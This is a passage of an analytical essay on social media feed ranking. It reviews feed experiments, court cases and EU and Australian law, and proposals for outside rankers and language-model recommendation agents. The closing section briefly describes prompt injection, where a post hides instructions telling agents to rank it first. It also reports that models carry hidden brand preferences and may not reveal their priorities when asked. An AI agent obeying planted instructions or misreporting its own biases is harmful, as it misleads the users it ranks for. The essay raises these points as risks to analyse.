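Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a similar complaint to Australian reporters in September 2026. He said that chronological feeds fill up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, that engagement can fall by as much as 50%, and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). These are a company's claims about its own product, made while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. By 24 November, the bill had advanced further in the Senate (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*).

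Constantin replies that the legislators regard time on the platform as the harm, so they want the fall Mosseri warns of. He accepts the point about brands, which is harder to answer, but adds that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranked feed rewarded them for it.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Independent evidence on chronological feeds comes from a collaboration between Meta and academics during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some volunteers a chronological feed and left others with their usual one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

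According to the science news service Scimex, people with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time spent by about 21%. This is much less than Mosseri's 50%, but his was an upper figure for engagement, which can fall further than time spent.

On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It also showed them 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's ranking had evidently kept people from seeing a good deal of unreliable material, as defenders of platforms say.

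None of this measurably changed people's political attitudes. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* (Grossmann, 2023) presents this and the other Meta experiments as evidence that they are, which goes further than the results allow. The chronological feed showed people more political content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. The volunteers had also used the algorithm for years before giving it up. In the later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed people's priorities, but switching it off did not reverse this.

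Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Grossmann's. It cites another of the Meta studies, in which Facebook's usual feed contained more uncivil language than a feed with about a third less content from like-minded sources. Ranking clearly changes how much divisive material people see, even if three months of seeing less of it doesn't change their politics.

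### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a chronological feed changes so much at once that it is hard to tell what causes any effect. Other researchers have targeted only the posts they suspected of doing harm. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen part of the group, the extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

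One of the researchers wrote in ProMarket that over six weeks, these people spent about 9% less time on Facebook and clicked on fewer advertisements. They spent more time on other services like Reddit, so Facebook would have lost some of their attention to competitors if it had cleaned up its feed itself. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

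The lost time doesn't show that people missed the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future, and some of the toxic posts raised the amount they asked for. This is causal evidence that a post can attract people and still leave them worse off, though the effect on welfare varied from post to post.

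Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied effects on political feeling. Their study appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten posts in participants' feeds.

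The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer for ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days, an extension began pushing hostile posts far down one group's feed and adding them to another's. Each group had its own control group.

Pushing hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the effects went in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts are the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

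People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and people who saw more hostile posts reported more of both. These differences had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

It is less clear how much this would reduce engagement on X. In the 2024 version of the study, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog, reporting on the published version, said that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also described a slight fall in engagement. A small drop is the safer assumption, since it fits what happened when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts.

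### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest and longest of these field tests of new formulas comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between opposing groups, then tested three of the entries and two methods of their own choosing:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
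- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied expectations, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
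- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics the person had already seen.

The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept a browser extension for at least a week. The extension re-ranked the top of their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Only about half of the 9,386 participants answered a later survey, at a similar rate in every group. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election, but people had used the new rankings for only about three to four months by the final survey in January.

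The table shows effects relative to the platforms' own rankings. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and use is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
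| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On the 100-degree warmth scale alone, the gap between people's feelings towards their own side and the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, which just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so this fall would undo two and a half years of growth. The fall is less than 4% of the average gap of about 40 degrees.

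The researchers estimate that about half of the fall in the index came from people feeling warmer towards the other side, and the rest from people feeling cooler towards their own. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. The index treats both as improvements, but someone who has only become disillusioned with her own party may not see that as an improvement.

People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. News knowledge didn't improve either. Even people who got Add News were no better than the control group at telling real headlines from altered ones.

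Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval is the closest to the principle behind Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. This is weak evidence against using bridging to rank feeds, because the experiment was too small to distinguish the effects of the five rankings, and because Diverse Approval used a language model's guesses about what each side would value instead of ratings from real people. Nobody had systematically checked those guesses.

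### What the new rankings cost the platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, emphasizes the rise in use on X. The researchers conclude that we can't assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, welcomes the study but objects to the announcement's headline, because use fell on two of the three platforms.

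Stafford's objection is fair. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, so a drop of 0.37 minutes is about 7%, which is a lot for a company that sells advertising. On the three platforms combined, use fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which could be chance.

The combined figures for all five rankings also need some caution, because the changes in use are almost identical, down to the third decimal place, to those the study gives for the two Uprank Bridging methods combined. A simple average of the five rankings would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. The reported totals therefore seem to reflect mainly two of the five methods, and the typical change was probably smaller, whether use rose or fell.

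Nobody knows why people used X more. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternative rankings a relief and stayed longer. This explanation fits four of the rankings but not Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute a day.

Because all five estimates are in the same direction, Stafford also suggests that the platforms' normal feeds tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be an improvement. But the researchers picked these five alternatives because they expected them to help, and only two had a significant effect. In the Meta experiments, a chronological feed had no measurable effect on polarization, so replacing the algorithm isn't enough by itself.

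Users' reported experience also got slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. This measure covers whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team say they had no real chance to refine the rankings with users, and that more news about the other side may just be "kind of a downer". Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but the worst effect on experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by nearly as much without a significant effect on experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

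### A feed that limits extreme users, and feeds built for deliberation

William Brady and colleagues had more control over what people saw, because Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users got a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The last of these moved down posts by people who post very heavily, which removed the advantage a chronological feed gives them. It also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

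Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The feed also led them to underestimate how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

The diversified feed exposed people to less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate idea of those norms. After the election, people with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace it, but the result may not hold elsewhere, because Bluesky's users lean left and may have little interest in partisan fights with conservatives, who are mostly on other platforms.

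In a laboratory-style experiment, Jason Burton and colleagues tested whether ranking can help people reach agreement or get facts right. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans voted on 72 short argumentative posts about six topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Half were liberals and half were conservatives.

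Feeds of posts popular with the reader's own political side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Feeds of posts that both sides had approved increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. A third method selected posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate, and it improved accuracy more than random or engagement-based selection did. A feed designed to increase agreement may not improve accuracy, and vice versa.

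Readers rated the personalized engagement feeds as more insightful, even though those feeds left them with the least accurate beliefs. A platform that asked users which posts were insightful and ranked posts by their answers would therefore have chosen the feeds that misinformed them.

### The experiments compared

| Study | Design | Duration | Main outcome | Cost to engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
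| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, about 44,000 people | Three months | No measured change in political attitudes | About a fifth less time |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden on Facebook, X and YouTube, 742 people | Six weeks | People's own posts became less toxic | About 9% less time on Facebook |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or added on X, 1,256 people | One week, after three days without changes | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | None significant in the 2024 version, slight in the published one |
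| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, 9,386 people | Six months | Polarization down 0.027 standard deviations | Less use of Facebook and Reddit, more of X |
| Brady and colleagues | Three feeds on Bluesky, 2,000 people | Eight weeks | Less toxicity and a truer idea of others' norms with the diversified feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Burton and colleagues | Feeds of three posts chosen in five ways, 1,000 people | One online experiment | More agreement or more accuracy, depending on the ranking | Use not measured, but people rated engagement feeds more insightful |

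The two figures that researchers most often compare measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, their warmth towards the other party changed by only 0.75 degrees.

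### Why the effects are small

The new rankings applied to only a small part of what most participants saw on social media. The browser extensions used by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues worked on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, but half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Changing so small a share of what they saw was unlikely to transform their politics.

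The effect also seems to depend on the platform, perhaps because X had more hostility to remove. Among participants who hadn't used X before the experiment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant.

A small effect can still be worth having if it lasts. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly brief ones such as a single conversation. The review found that these shift feelings by an average of 5.4 degrees, but there is little evidence that the change lasts. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it in place for years.

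In all the field experiments, participants read posts by people who were writing for the platforms' ordinary rankings. Stray and colleagues expect a full rollout to have a larger effect, because journalists and politicians would adapt to what the new formula rewards, and because less polarized people share less polarizing material. People wrote less toxic posts after seeing fewer toxic ones, which gives this expectation some support.

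But producers could also adapt in ways that weaken the effect. Facebook's formula for "meaningful" interactions rewarded comments, and some publishers found that quarrels drew the most comments. If a feed rewarded compassion and personal stories, a campaign could present an attack on immigrants as a sad story about a neighbour. Stray and colleagues found a harmless version of this problem when they tried to reward nuance and their classifier mostly picked out long comments. They dropped the classifier before the experiment, but if a platform had kept it, users would soon have written longer comments.

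### Less polarization is also a value judgement

Most of these experiments judge a feed at least partly by its effect on affective polarization, or hostility between parties. Researchers have good practical reasons for this, since Americans have answered the same questions about warmth towards each party for decades, and no comparable scale exists for whether people saw what was important. Affective polarization is therefore a proxy, and choosing it commits researchers to the view that warmer feelings between parties are better.

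Many people would agree, but the case depends partly on what hostility leads to. Stray and colleagues argue that hostility weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence, though they acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for those links. Their experiment reduced polarization without changing support for violence. They say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it. A thermometer rating can't show which of these has happened, because it falls both when someone hears a lie about the other party and when she learns that its leaders have done something terrible.

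A feed could also score well on this measure while leaving out things people need to know. From mid-November, Diverse Approval inserted only posts of national interest, and Challenging Stereotypes excluded posts that its language model classified as niche or too pessimistic. Neither was likely to insert a notice about lead in one town's water, and none of the surveys would have shown that anyone had missed it.

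## Who has the authority to decide what ranks as important?

The researchers who tested less polarizing feeds chose that target themselves. Someone has to choose the target of every ranking, and there are serious defenders of giving that choice to the company that runs the service, the person reading, the state acting for the public, or a range of competing rankers that people can choose among. These defenders could agree on all the evidence about feeds and still disagree about who should choose, because a person can be entitled to make a decision even if they make it badly.

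### The company as editor

People who defend a company's authority to rank its feed think it is doing the same job as a newspaper editor, who needs nobody's permission to put a flood on page one and a celebrity wedding on page nine. They argue that somebody has to put one post above another, that the company built the service, and that readers who dislike the result can leave. Their best argument is that if companies may not decide, governments probably will, and governments have a strong interest in controlling what people read about them.

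American courts have often accepted the comparison between ranking and editing. They consider it because the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a ranking only if the ranking expresses something.

Search King, an advertising broker, sold links on sites with high PageRanks. Google lowered the PageRank of Search King's own sites, which then lost visitors, and Search King sued. According to Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, a federal court in Oklahoma refused in January 2003 to make Google restore the scores. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance and therefore "inherently subjective in nature". The court found nothing provably false in it, even though Google conceded that it had deliberately set the scores below what its formula would have given. It also said Google owed no website a particular rank, or any rank at all. In its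 final ruling that May, the court called the rankings "constitutionally protected opinions", according to *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, a paper Google commissioned.

Brin and Page had called PageRank an objective measure, and Search King's side used this against Google. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003) quotes a commenter, apparently Search King's lawyer, who asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. The same page suggests that PageRank reflects the collective judgement of everyone who writes web pages, not that of any particular person. If so, the opinion is theirs and Google only adds it up. But people at Google decided that selling links undermined the system and punished a seller, so the court's reasoning fits the demotion better than it fits the formula.

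In Zhang v. Baidu (2014), writers and activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for excluding work about China's democracy movement from its search results in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, reasoning that Baidu had as much right to favour other systems of government as the activists had to promote democracy. The plaintiffs' own complaint supported this reasoning, because it accused Baidu of excluding the work deliberately. The case also shows that anyone who accepts the editorial view has to grant this authority even to companies whose judgement they despise.

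The most important ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws from Texas and Florida. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The majority compared Facebook's main feed to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade whose organizers may turn a group away. They reasoned that selecting and ordering other people's speech is itself expression, even for a company that accepts nearly everything. The Court did not decide whether either law could stand, and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

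### A mirror or a judgement

The Supreme Court based its reasoning on the written rules that Facebook and YouTube use to decide which posts to remove, label or demote. In a footnote, the majority said it did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes the choice that the First Amendment protects when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts those are.

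Lawyers disagree about what the footnote means. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, concluded that the Court had signalled protection only for ranking that enforces a platform's own content rules. McBrien works for a privacy group that later supported California in court. An expert interviewed by First Amendment Watch found it very hard to imagine a ranking algorithm programmed without any editorial decision.

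California's law on "addictive feeds" requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a child a feed that selects other users' posts using information about that child. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that personalized feeds lie on a spectrum, from algorithms that promote the platform's own message to those that give users' revealed preferences back to them. The industry association challenging the law could not show where each of its members' feeds lay on that spectrum, so the court left this part of the law in force. Meta then sued in its own name (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025), as did TikTok and Google.

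The three companies lost the first round on 5 August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila issued *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They had argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly "we think this will interest you". Meta said its message was that users' "particular interests and preferences are reflected" on its services. Davila replied that such a feed is "merely a mirror". He accepted that a rule against hate speech is expressive, because it has a "moral valence" and conveys that the company thinks hate speech is bad. But with these feeds, the company decides only to show whatever will interest the user, and the user's data determine what that is. YouTube shows someone cat videos for that reason, not because its managers think highly of cats. The companies pointed out that people had chosen to maximize engagement, but Davila did not consider that choice a message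 either.

Masnick objects that this reasoning gives a company the right to block speech but not to recommend it (*Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, 2026). Law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, have told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment protects decisions about how to say things as well as what to say (MediaPost, *Watchdogs, Experts*, 2026). Meta, Google and TikTok also failed to have California's social media law suspended during their appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In October, California argued in a court filing that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

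"Mirror" is the wrong word for how feeds work, because Twitter's formula could put a complaint above or below a holiday photo for the same user, depending on how many likes a reply was worth. This doesn't refute Davila's legal conclusion, though, because a formula can be full of value judgements without expressing any of them to anyone. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till, for example, has made a judgement about what it wants customers to do, but few people would call this a statement.

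The companies helped create this problem. Facebook's policy of talking about user preferences instead of quality made it harder for critics to accuse the company of bias, but in court the same language suggests that the company has no opinion to protect.

A company that calls its ranking a judgement takes on more responsibility for the results. Section 230, a law from 1996, generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a choking "challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the main claims proceed. Citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, the judges reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's own expression, Section 230 doesn't cover it. They suggested the result might have been different if the girl had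 found the video by searching.

Critics of that ruling reply that Congress passed Section 230 so that services could edit what they carry without becoming liable for all of it, and that a company can therefore claim both protections consistently. Their reading of the law's purpose is reasonable, but it leaves a company as free as an editor and much less liable. Even if a company calls its feed a mirror, plaintiffs can sue over the feed's design. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed without deciding whether Section 230 applied, as Stanciuc reported in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026).

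### The user's authority in law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some authority over their own feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

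Article 27 assumes that a company can put into words what its system treats as important. That assumption was fairly realistic for Twitter's 2023 formula, which had a short list of weights. It is less realistic when a large model makes the predictions, since "we show posts you are likely to reply to" doesn't explain why the model predicted that a user would reply to a particular post.

Article 38 assumes that people may refuse to have their behaviour treated as evidence of what matters to them. It doesn't specify what should replace that evidence. A chronological feed and a list of the country's most popular posts would both comply, though they reflect quite different views of importance.

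Shortly before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram handled users' choice of feed. Both apps offered feeds without profiling, but the option was hard to find, and they went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep each user's choice until the user changed it, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. The ruling was interim, and Meta said it would appeal. The judge's reasoning supports the view that a user's deliberate choice should outrank what they tap on afterwards.

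Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill would go further and make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. A prompt makes everyone decide, including people who would never look for the option in a menu. The bill's supporters count time on the platform as a harm, whereas Meta, as Constantin points out, has presented extra time on Instagram as a success. Both judge a feed's worth to people by the time they spend on it, and disagree only about whether more time is good or bad. But an extra half hour might be well spent if someone is reading about her own operation.

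California's "addictive feeds" law exempts posts that a user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, so it ranks a request above an inference from behaviour. But it gives parents the final say for children, limiting their personalized feeds to an hour a day unless a parent changes the setting. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) argues that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommendations. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) objects that it makes lawful content harder for them to find efficiently.

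Davila answered that teenagers can still search for anything. This is only partly convincing, because people can search only for things they already have some idea of. A boy with a rare illness may not know that anyone his age makes videos about it. He could follow such people once he had found them, but people often find them through a recommender.

All these laws let users, or their parents, refuse the company's ranking. None gives them the means to replace it with their own.

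### The state acting for the public

Even if a user has authority over her own feed, her neighbours may need her to know things she wouldn't choose to see, such as that there is lead in the town's water. An elected council answers to every resident, including those who never use Facebook, whereas the company answers to its owners. Governments already require warnings on medicines and send emergency alerts to phones without asking people whether they are interested. Defenders of state authority would extend this practice to feeds. Deepak P and colleagues describe a similar idea for search, "societal relevance", under which an engine would also rank pages by whether they benefit society.

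American law leaves governments little room to decide what platforms promote. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected Texas's aim of correcting the mix of views on platforms and said that few dangers to free expression are greater than letting a government do so. It cited an earlier case in which it had struck down a California order requiring a utility to include a consumer group's material in the envelopes with its bills. A law making Facebook promote a campaigner's posts about lead would probably fail too. The majority accepted that governments may regulate the structure of a market. Cable companies, for example, have to carry local television stations, because the aim was to keep those stations in business rather than to balance opinions.

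California also required platforms to hide like counts from children by default. Nelson held that this was probably unconstitutional because a like count communicates something, but the court left the restriction on personalized feeds in force. A state may therefore find it harder to hide a popularity count than to stop a company from using likes to personalize a feed, even though the Music Lab experiments showed that visible counts alone can make success more unequal.

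The Digital Services Act gives the state a more indirect role. The largest platforms must assess whether their systems, including their recommenders, create serious risks to elections, public debate or people's health, and reduce those risks. Regulators check the results, but companies still write the formulas. Under this approach, public importance mainly means avoiding harm, so a platform could comply without showing anyone the notice about lead.

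The main objection is that governments also have their own interests. "Risk to public debate" is vague enough that a government facing a corruption scandal might apply it to reporting on the scandal. Regulators and courts reduce that danger, but only in countries where they are independent of the government.

### Competing rankers

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 that platforms should hand much of the labeling and ranking of posts to outside companies, which they called middleware. The platform would keep the accounts and posts, and users would choose which companies to use. One person might pick a ranker run by a newspaper, and another might pick one run by a church or a medical charity.

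Fukuyama and colleagues worry mainly about concentrated power. Even a company that ranks content well today could be sold, and one decision by its new owner could change what hundreds of millions of people read. With many rankers, a society wouldn't have to agree on what is important, and no single mistake would reach everyone. The proposal also fits American law better than content rules do, because *Moody* left governments free to enforce competition law.

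Bluesky lets anyone create a custom feed by running a server with their own ranking rule. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests an ordered list of post identifiers from the server, then fetches and displays those posts. The feed's author controls the order without having to build a social network. This openness let Brady and colleagues test three different feeds there.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platforms, supports letting outside companies rank users' feeds, but in 2021 she described the practical problems. Privacy is among the hardest. To rank a woman's Facebook feed, an outside company would have to see what her friends post, including her sister's account of a miscarriage, which the sister meant only for friends. The woman cannot consent to that on her sister's behalf. Rankers could use only public posts, but on Facebook this would leave out much of what people care about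 most. They could also run on the user's own phone, which would keep the posts from outside companies but limit how much computing the rankers can do. Bluesky mostly avoids the problem because its posts are public.

Another worry is that people would choose rankers that flatter them, leaving a town with no news in common. Lazar's argument that people need to know what others have seen makes this a serious objection. But personalized feeds already give every user a different list. If ten rankers served a town of 50,000 people and each showed all its subscribers the same main stories, an average of 5,000 people would share each list. Residents would then have more news in common than they do now, unless the rankers personalized their lists too.

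Low uptake may be the biggest obstacle to middleware. Most people in the study by Gauthier and colleagues had kept X's default feed, although they could all have switched to the chronological one. Losing a few demanding customers often pushes a company to improve its product for everyone, but a person who switches rankers stays on the platform and still sees its advertisements. Defenders of middleware would do better to propose asking every user to choose a ranker when opening an account, much as Australia wants platforms to prompt people about ranking. Someone would still have to draw up the list of choices and pay the rankers, and Keller counts their income among the unsolved problems.

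### An agent that ranks for one person

A language model could make choosing easier by ranking material according to each user's own instructions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*. They object that existing recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power, rely on a narrow view of behaviour and weaken people's control over their own attention. Under their proposal, a user would tell an agent what she wants and why, and the agent would look for suitable material across services. She could ask for local news without crime stories, or for the best case against her own view of a new tax, and correct the agent when it misunderstood.

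The agent would not need records of millions of other people's clicks, since it can read a post and judge whether it fits what she asked for. This would also help with new or obscure posts, which have few clicks to learn from.

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. An agent can rank only what it can find, so a platform that blocks agents keeps much of its power. Reading everything is also expensive. An agent that considers 2,000 posts of 50 words each reads 100,000 words a day for one person, about the length of a novel. Someone could also hide instructions in a post telling agents to rank the post first, an attack known as prompt injection. These attackers would target every user's agent, whereas link spammers tried to fool a single search engine.

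The user would also depend on the company that makes the agent. Models have preferences of their own. Chen and Koudas found that a company's name affected which broadband offers a model recommended. Asking the agent to explain its priorities may not reveal them, as Trienes and colleagues found with older models. A user could give two companies' agents the same instructions and posts, then look at what only one of them left out. Few people would do this often, but a consumer group could do it for them.

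Such tests would put much pressure on a company only if users could easily switch agents, and an agent becomes harder to leave as it learns more about its user. The man who gave up drinking could tell his agent so once and never see another whisky review. But he would then have told a company something that his old feed had, at most, inferred from his clicks, and he would need a law or a contract to stop the company from using it for advertising.
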